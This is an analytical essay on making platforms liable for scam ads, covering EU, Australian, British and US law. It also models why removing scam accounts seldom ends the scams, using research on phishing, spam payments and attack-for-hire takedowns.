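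Suppose an ad leads to a copy of a bank's website, where a customer types in a password and a thief uses it to take €700. The bank refunds the customer and can recover the €700 from Meta if Meta knew about the ad and left it up. Now suppose an ad shows Keir Starmer praising Quantum AI, and the viewer sends €9,000 to a fake trading platform. The bank owes no refund because the viewer approved the payment and nobody pretended to be a bank. Meta therefore owes the bank nothing, even if a hundred people had reported the ad.

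The bank would also have to cover the €9,000 if it had good grounds to suspect fraud and sent the money anyway. But the clause that lets banks recover money from platforms doesn't mention such payments, so the bank would apparently have to bear the loss itself.

Timing narrows the rule further. Banks will have to notify platforms when they trace a fraud to online content, but many investment campaigns last only a few hours. The notice may arrive after the ad has gone, and the scammer can upload the same video from an unreported account. Lawyers may also argue about what counts as knowledge. If Meta's software scores an advertiser as 90 per cent likely to be a fraudster, and Meta therefore charges it more, a bank could reasonably claim that Meta knew enough to be liable.

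The rule should still make it more expensive for platforms to ignore reports, as they did with about a fifth of those in BEUC's test. It would also change who pays for some phishing. At present the bank pays first, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) explains. In October the court ruled that a Polish bank had to refund an unauthorised payment of about €700 immediately, even if it thought the customer had been grossly negligent, though it could try to recover the money from her afterwards.

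Another part of the same law may do more about fake investments, because a licence is harder to fake than an identity. The largest platforms will have to ask anyone advertising regulated financial services for proof of authorisation, and refuse those who don't supply it. They must also make their best efforts to check the proof against official registers, as long as software can do this without disproportionate effort. A scammer could still copy a real firm's registration number, or get a shoe ad approved and swap in the investment later.

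Parliament's economic committee approved the rules on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, probably not before autumn 2028. *PSD3/PSR* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, notes that negotiators discussed wider liability for technology companies but left it out.

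### Australia and Britain

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to take steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. One free complaints service will handle disputes with any of them, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page from ASIC, the country's financial regulator. Companies had to join the service by 1 September 2026, and most of the other duties start on 31 March 2027.

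The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes penalties of up to A$50 million per violation and a right for victims to sue for damages. It also describes a proposal in the draft rules to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, without a full investigation. For victims of fake investments, this framework looks more promising than the EU's payment rules, because a platform's duty doesn't depend on a bank refunding the victim first. The effect of the penalties will depend heavily on how regulators count violations. Taiwan's law also allowed a large fine for each ad, but officials treated 1,686 ads as one failure.

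Britain passed its duties on fraudulent advertising in 2023, but they aren't yet in force. Ofcom, the regulator, first had to decide which services they covered, and it published that list only after "a long delay", according to *Fraudulent Advertising*, a note by another law firm, Wiggin. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) on the draft codes for platforms closed in October. According to PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code*, the drafts contain nearly 40 measures, and the final version should appear by mid-2027. The drafts cover only paid ads, so a scammer who switches to ordinary posts would escape them, and they don't create a system for platforms to repay victims.

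### American lawsuits and Section 230

In the United States, victims and local governments have gone to court. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing Reuters' reporting and alleging that the company "knowingly and intentionally" exposed users to fraud. Meta said it strongly disagreed. Rhode Island and the County of Santa Clara followed with the lawsuits described earlier.

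Three people from Florida, Georgia and Illinois filed a class action against Meta in San Francisco in September 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that Facebook or Instagram ads allegedly led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers told them to transfer money or cryptocurrency. When the plaintiffs tried to withdraw it, they found their balances were fictitious.

Meta's most important defence in such cases is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else provided. If a scammer wrote the ad, Meta can argue that only the scammer is responsible for its content, however much Meta earned from showing it.

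Section 230 doesn't protect a platform from liability for material it helped to create, at least where the platform contributed to what makes the material unlawful. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest used this argument when he sued Meta over scam ads that used his face. In June 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss *Forrest v. Meta* under Section 230, because it was unclear how far Meta's advertising tools had shaped the ads.

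The three victims similarly claim that Meta actively takes part in the "creation, placement, and targeting" of scam ads. Jeff Horwitz's test is a useful example for them because Meta's software offered to add false promises to his ad. But many scammers presumably write their own ads, so the plaintiffs may need to show what Meta's tools did to the particular ads that deceived them. Most scam ads disappear from the Ad Library when they stop running, so Meta may be the only party that still has the evidence.

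Plaintiffs can also sue Meta for breaking its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), two users sued after buying goods through deceptive ads. A federal appeals court let them pursue a claim that Meta had broken a promise in its terms to act against such ads, but found that Section 230 blocked their other claims, including negligence. This route is narrow, and Meta could narrow it further by promising less. State lawsuits over misleading statements also concern Meta's own words, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

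Americans reported losing about $1.45 billion in 2025 to scams that began on Facebook, WhatsApp or Instagram. Repaying even the reported losses for that one year would cost Meta more than all the penalties it expected. But some of those scams involved no ads, and no court has yet ordered Meta to repay any of this money.

### Wrongful bans

The best argument for liability is that a platform can act before anyone loses money. It sees the ad first, can find out who is paying for it and knows who clicked. It also knows more than any regulator about which checks work. A law that made the platform pay for losses would let it choose the cheapest way to prevent them.

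But a platform that pays for every scam it misses, and nothing for the honest firms it bans by mistake, may ban far too many. Suppose that banning an account costs the platform $500 in lost income, and leaving a scammer alone costs it $9,000 in compensation to one victim. If p is the probability of fraud, the platform saves money by banning whenever

p × $9,000 > $500

which is true of any advertiser with a score above about 6 per cent. Among advertisers who score 7 per cent, 93 in 100 would be honest. Meta's 95 per cent threshold protects honest firms at the victims' expense, and this rule would do the reverse.

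A platform could avoid many wrongful bans by holding suspicious ads for review. A law could also excuse platforms from liability if they had taken reasonable precautions, or require platforms to compensate firms they had banned carelessly.

The EU's payment rules reduce the risk by making platforms liable only for content they know about, but a shop could falsely report a competitor's ads as fraudulent. The platform would have a financial incentive to accept the report, because it is liable only if it leaves the ads up. Making liability depend on knowledge may also discourage companies from looking for scams. The lawsuits against Meta rely heavily on its own staff's estimates, and there would be less evidence against a company that had never counted its scam ads.

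The extra checks would probably affect small advertisers most. Meta's quoted price of at least $20 to verify an advertiser is trivial for a bank but significant for someone spending $50 to advertise a village fair. Platforms could absorb the cost, raise prices or stop accepting very small orders.

The Australian Government (2026) uses tests based on revenue and active users to exempt small platforms in its rules for the framework. These tests spare new companies a burden they may not be able to carry, but they also help scammers identify platforms that are not required to check them.

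### Banks or platforms?

Banks have a financial interest in arguing for laws that pass the cost of their refunds on to platforms. They also have a fair point, because they can't remove the ad and may see only an ordinary transfer that the customer insists is genuine. Call centres in the "Scam Empire" leak coached victims to say so.

But banks can stop payments that platforms never see. A victim of an investment scam may make a dozen transfers over several weeks, and each one gives the bank a chance to notice. If a platform had to cover the whole loss, the bank would have less reason to look for fraud. The EU's approach of making a bank pay when it ignored its own suspicions is therefore sensible. It would be more balanced if a platform that ignored reports of the same scam also had to pay part of the loss.

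*Shared Liability*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, opposed an earlier, broader European proposal to make platforms share losses. It argued that the proposal would create legal uncertainty and that compulsory refunds attract false claims. Such claims are a real danger when refunds are automatic, as Australia proposes for small losses, but less of a problem when victims must go to the police, as the EU will require in bank impersonation cases.

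Companies may also protect themselves by refusing whole groups of customers. The Digital Economy Council of Australia's *DECA SPF Submission* (2026) warns that the new duties could entrench "debanking", in which banks close or refuse the accounts of lawful firms they consider risky. The council is a trade body for the digital asset businesses that would lose their accounts, but its fear is reasonable, because a bank that pays for fraud sent to crypto exchanges can reduce its bill by blocking payments to all of them.

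### No results yet

Nobody has measured the effect of making platforms liable for scam losses, because the main duties in Europe, Australia and Britain haven't started and the American cases are undecided. Figures exist for Taiwan's law, but it fines platforms for failing to verify or disclose advertisers and doesn't routinely make them cover victims' losses.

The threat of regulation has changed Meta's behaviour, though not always in the way governments wanted. Meta focused its 2024 plan on countries where it expected regulators to act soon, and its policy staff boasted of stalling rules in Europe, Singapore, Britain and elsewhere. On the rough estimate above, each year without effective rules everywhere is worth about $2 billion to the company.

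Australia will probably provide the first real test. Researchers there can compare the months before and after 31 March 2027 if they start sampling the ads people see early enough. They should also sample ads in New Zealand, because scammers who lose their Australian audience can use the same English-language videos there.

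## Why removing accounts seldom ends a profitable scam

Fines and liability give platforms a reason to remove more scam accounts. Whether scammers give up depends on how much an account earns before the platform removes it and how much a replacement costs.

### A simple model

Suppose a scammer pays c to open an ad account, which then earns g a day after the cost of the ads. Every day there is the same chance, h, that the platform removes it. If h is 10 per cent, the account lasts ten days on average, and in general it lasts 1 ÷ h days. The expected profit is therefore

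g ÷ h − c

Agencies rented accounts to a Reuters reporter for $30 or less each. If a $30 account earns $100 a day (an invented figure), it pays for itself in about seven hours. A $500 account would take five days.

| Daily chance of removal | Average life | Expected profit if an account costs $30 | Expected profit if it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | $1,970 | $1,500 |
| 10% | 10 days | $970 | $500 |
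| 20% | 5 days | $470 | $0 |
| 50% | 2 days | $170 | −$300 |

A platform can make a scam unprofitable by removing a fifth of the scammer's accounts each day if each account costs $500, but at $30 an account, the scammer still makes money even when the platform removes half of them each day.

Even this overstates the damage to someone who can replace an account immediately. At a 10 per cent daily chance of removal, that scammer buys a new $30 account about every ten days, and so spends $3 a day out of earnings of $100. Delay does far more damage. If finding another account takes ten days, the scammer earns nothing half the time, and average profit falls from $97 a day to $48.50.

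| | Measures that affect it | What AI does to it |
|---|---|---|
| c, the cost of an account | Identity checks, action against account sellers | Lowers it, through forged documents and automatic sign-ups |
| g, the daily earnings | Penalty prices, spending limits for new accounts, bank checks, warnings to victims | Probably raises it, through cheap translation and automated conversation |
| h, the chance of removal | Better detection, faster handling of reports, shared warnings | Lowers it when scammers vary their ads, raises it when platforms use AI to review more of them |

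Small changes in c make little difference. Google (2015) reported that it had made its ordinary accounts 30 to 40 per cent more expensive on the black market by studying how criminals registered them in bulk. The same increase would raise the price of a $30 ad account to $42 at most, and the scammer in the example would earn back the extra $12 in three hours.

For almost 20 years, researchers have studied other online businesses that kept returning after removals. These studies are a better guide than invented numbers, although none of the businesses worked exactly like scam advertising.

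### What faster removal achieved against phishing

Moore and Clayton checked reported phishing sites twice an hour for eight weeks to see when they disappeared (*Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, 2007). The 1,695 ordinary sites lasted 62 hours on average, though half were gone within 20 hours.

The researchers estimated the number of victims from visitor statistics and 414 responses that careless phishers had left where others could read them. About half the responses were obvious fakes, including one that gave the address "123 Do you think I am Stupid Street". They estimated that a site removed within a day of the first report had 18 real victims, and that each further day online added eight more.

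By those figures, the average site had about 30 victims, and removing each site within a day would have spared 12 of them. That is well worth doing, but the phishers got most of their victims within that first day, and they moved on to new sites.

Scammers replaced things faster when they cost less. One gang, rock-phish, accounted for about half of all the reports. It ran its sites on hijacked computers, and on days when it lost many of these it also added many, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. For web addresses, which the gang had to buy, the correlation was only 0.34. Moore and Clayton suggest that the gang had automated adding computers but still added web addresses by hand.

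The gang also gained time by moving to registrars that hadn't dealt with it before. Its Hong Kong and Chinese web addresses lasted much longer in the first month it used such addresses than later, when the registrars had learned what to look for.

Defenders wasted time by not sharing what they knew. According to a later study by the same researchers, which CircleID (2008) describes, phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them didn't know about them. Sharing lists of known phishing sites is probably one of the cheapest ways to get them removed sooner.

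Removal achieves least when scammers can easily return to the same place. Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, warned 1,545 organisations that their websites or servers were hosting PDF files that led people to scams. Many deleted the files, but 97 per cent of the notified websites later served new ones. Most organisations had evidently not fixed whatever had let the scammers in.

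### Closing the payment route

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of a spam business that was hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam emails sent between August and October 2010, followed them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and bought things from those shops. For 76 purchases, they could see which bank had taken the money.

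Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods the spam advertised. A new web address cost less than a dollar, but a new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers kept buying the goods for another four months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one bank appeared that wasn't on the original list.

This showed where sellers were vulnerable, but nobody had yet tried closing their merchant accounts systematically. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules and brand owners began complaining about particular accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *Priceless* using 429 successful orders from 40 sales programmes over two years and records of about 170 complaints.

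An account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The seller could also lose the money the bank had held back to cover refunds, commonly 10 per cent of sales for three to six months. In many cases that could exceed $1 million, so losing an account became very expensive.

Sellers of pirated software did worst. One large software company complained about all their programmes, then about each new account they opened. Programmes began closing in late November 2011, and soon a member of an underground forum wrote that all of them had gone, though at least two survived by dropping the company's products. The complaints may not be the only cause, because a Latvian bank that several programmes used collapsed at about the same time. The researchers' purchases stop in mid-2012, about eight months into the campaign of complaints, so they don't show whether the sellers came back later.

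Online pharmacies were more resilient. When a complaint closed a pharmacy's account, the researchers' purchases stopped working altogether in only 4 of 32 cases, no higher than the rate for accounts that disappeared without a complaint (26 of 141). Most pharmacies moved to another bank. They also disguised their sales. In 2010 about 90 per cent of their transactions carried the correct code for medicines, but by the end of the study nearly 70 per cent carried false codes, such as those for groceries or cosmetics.

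However, evading removal could reduce sales. Some pharmacies began asking customers for identity documents, partly to keep out investigators making test purchases. One affiliate complained that only about a tenth of orders now went through. A pharmacy that survived this way kept its account but lost most of its sales, so g fell even though the removal had failed.

Fake shops that advertise on Facebook still need merchant accounts, as do sellers of Trump coins who add a monthly charge, so persistent complaints should work against them. Investment scams are harder to stop this way because call-centre agents can now explain over the phone how to buy cryptocurrency. When sellers of pirated software could no longer take card payments in 2012, they tried Bitcoin without success, presumably because few customers knew how to use it.

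Ad platforms could hold money back, as banks do. A platform could take, say, a $500 deposit from each new advertiser and return it after six months if the advertiser had been honest. A shop would lose the use of the money for that time, but a scammer would usually lose all of it. The platform would need a good appeals process for shops it banned by mistake. It also shouldn't be allowed to keep forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from letting scammers in.

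### Closing whole markets

Police have many years of experience fighting attack-for-hire websites. For $10 or $20 a month, these sites flood a computer with traffic until it drops offline. Many customers are gamers who want to disconnect an opponent.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured attacks through decoy computers that the attackers unknowingly used, then compared the number of attacks after each intervention with the number expected from the trend and the time of year. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger international operation, using several sets of attack records and traffic to the seized websites.

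| Intervention | Change in attacks | How long it lasted | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker forum closes its section for these services, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize one large site, Webstresser, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
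| Police seize 49 web addresses and make several arrests, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | Little or none | – | Vu and colleagues |

None of these had a control group, and other events may have contributed. But *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the FBI's 2018 operation, used traffic records from internet providers and also found only a temporary fall.

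Closing a forum where the sites advertised had the longest-lasting effect. Customers had used it to find and compare the sites, and afterwards had to search through scattered chat channels. Social media ads play a similar role for investment scams.

More than half of the attack-for-hire sites seized in 2022 came back, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than before. Replacing the website was easy, but regular customers didn't know the new address. Scam advertisers don't have this problem, because they seldom depend on regular customers and the platform's own software shows their ads to new people. Taking down attack-for-hire sites therefore probably did more damage than removing an ad account does.

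It is unclear why the second wave did so little. Operators may have learned to keep a spare site ready, or 13 addresses may have been too few to matter. Police have continued the seizures, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that they took 53 more addresses that April. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary by the Cambridge researchers, argues for making the market feel permanently unstable instead of hoping to end it with a single operation.

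One of the cheapest interventions addressed customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google ads warning people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising, but the effect wore off soon after the ads ended.

### How scammers adapt without understanding the detector

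Removals also change the ads that come next. Suppose scammers submit 1,000 ads, 900 showing a celebrity and 100 showing an invented retired nurse. A detector catches 95 per cent of the celebrity ads but only 40 per cent of the nurse ads. It stops 895 ads, or about 90 per cent.

Of the 105 ads that survive, 60 show the nurse. If scammers copy the surviving ads in the same proportions, about 571 of the next 1,000 will show her, and the detector will catch 64 per cent of that batch and 43 per cent of the one after. The catch rate falls even though the detector hasn't changed and no scammer needs to know how it works.

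Detectors select for scam ads that evade them, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A detector's accuracy on last year's ads therefore overstates how well it will do on next year's. A platform can get a fairer estimate by having people check a random sample of the new ads that the detector let through.

AI speeds this up by making it easy to turn one surviving ad into hundreds. But the surviving ads may also be less effective. An ad featuring an unknown nurse probably persuades fewer people than one featuring Keir Starmer. Similarly, pharmacies that replaced "Viagra" with "sildenafil citrate" to avoid trademark complaints risked confusing their customers. A detector may therefore have lowered g even if it loses accuracy.

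### Telling scammers less

A scammer who uploads 20 versions of an ad and gets the platform's decisions within minutes can start a second round of tests the same morning. If the decisions come a day later, the scammer can run only one round a day. The platform would have to keep the ads offline during the delay, or it would repeat the mistake Meta made with its Chinese agencies.

Platforms can also vary their checks. If one new advertiser in ten had to pass a live video check, whatever its fraud score, scammers couldn't find a type of account that was always safe. A platform can close all of a network's accounts on the same day, so that the operator can't work out which one exposed the others. While it gathers evidence, the platform should quietly stop showing the network's ads so that people don't lose money to them.

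The online pharmacies are evidence that opponents learn from a visible pattern. Some worked out which buyers were investigators and refused cards from particular banks, so McCoy and colleagues had to obtain cards from several. British police have tried to make it harder for criminals to tell which services are real, by setting up fake attack-for-hire sites that warned anyone who registered. Vu and colleagues found signs in online discussions that users felt less safe and that some operators left the market, though seizures at the same time may explain much of this. There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether secrecy or delay slows scam advertisers.

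Secret and random enforcement would hurt honest advertisers. A shop whose ad disappears for a day without explanation can't correct the mistake, and may miss the weekend it was advertising for. With random checks, two identical shops get different treatment. Secrecy would also hide a platform's leniency along with its methods, as it hid Meta's ban threshold until the leak.

As a reasonable compromise, platforms could tell advertisers which rule they broke and let them appeal to a person, without revealing which clue led to their detection. Platforms could limit delays to new or suspicious accounts. Independent auditors could examine the hidden clues, since they aren't trying to get ads approved.

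### Advertisers that Meta could have recognised

All this matters less if a platform doesn't use the information it already has. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (September 2026) is an audit of ads for apps that make fake nudes, like the ads traced to GatherOne. These ads mostly aren't scams either, although Indicator found earlier that some of the services don't deliver the pictures.

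Indicator counted 11,336 such ads since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of them, but the ads reached millions of people. At least 5,909 of the 11,336 ads, or 52 per cent, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

Meta replied that criminals were again adapting their tactics to get around moderation, and that it would review the ads. Some surely were adapting, but a list of known names would have been enough to flag half the ads in the sample. The true proportion may be lower, since Indicator probably searched first for names it already knew, but nearly 6,000 ads is still a lot to miss.

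The ads often led to only a few destinations as well. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) traced 4,431 ads to 13 websites and six apps, an average of more than 230 ads each. One of the apps had over 100,000 downloads in Google's app store. Replacing an app with that many users would presumably cost its owner far more than a $30 ad account, so blocking every ad that led to it would raise c considerably. But cheap websites would be easier to replace, and cloaking can hide where an ad leads.

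In June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind an app called CrushAI. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company had run more than 87,000 ads through at least 135 Facebook pages, even though Meta said it had been acting against the company since 2023. Meta announced new detection technology at the same time as the lawsuit, but Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* describes thousands of new ads from the following months. In 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* examined another set of illegal ads. The accounts behind them were often empty shells that shared the same profile picture, which can be detected without advanced AI.

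### Where the model fails

The model assumes that every account faces the same risk of removal each day, which was not true of phishing sites. They lasted 62 hours on average. If their risk had been constant, half would have lasted at least 43 hours, but half were gone after 20 hours, while the longest-lived survived for more than 17 weeks. Sites that got through the first day evidently had a better chance of getting through the next. If ad accounts are similar, platforms should recheck old accounts as well as new ones.

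It also treats accounts as independent. If removing one account leads the platform to nine others, the scammer loses all ten and their earnings, and buying one replacement won't restore them. This is why it is so useful for a platform to look for shared phone numbers and profile pictures.

Removing a stolen account punishes its owner, as happened to the Fox News forecaster Adam Klotz, while the scammer, who paid little or nothing for it, loses little. Bouma-Sims and Reaves (2021), in *A First Look at Scams on YouTube*, found 668 scam videos, mostly offering free gift cards or game currency. Only 201 were gone five months later. A few of the 668 were on channels that had once held home videos and then been silent for years, which suggests that someone had hijacked them. The videos in the study weren't paid ads, but an old channel with a harmless history would be useful to a scammer for either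 kind of scam. Better protection against hijacking would do more about stolen accounts than a higher price for new ones.

Some operators run out of willing workers before they run out of money. In slides about attack-for-hire sites, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who manage the servers, because the work is tedious and low-status. If only one person in a group is willing to do it, constant removals may wear that person out even though each replacement is cheap. A small scam advertiser might give up for the same reason, though this is less likely if software opens its accounts automatically. But a call-centre network with hundreds of staff can hire someone else to do the work.

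Arrests are the most obvious exception to the model, which applies only if somebody is still there to open the next account. Their effect is hard to evaluate because police usually seize websites at the same time. The FBI's 2018 operation closed two of the three biggest attack-for-hire services, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market. By March 2019, one of the closed services had returned under a similar name.
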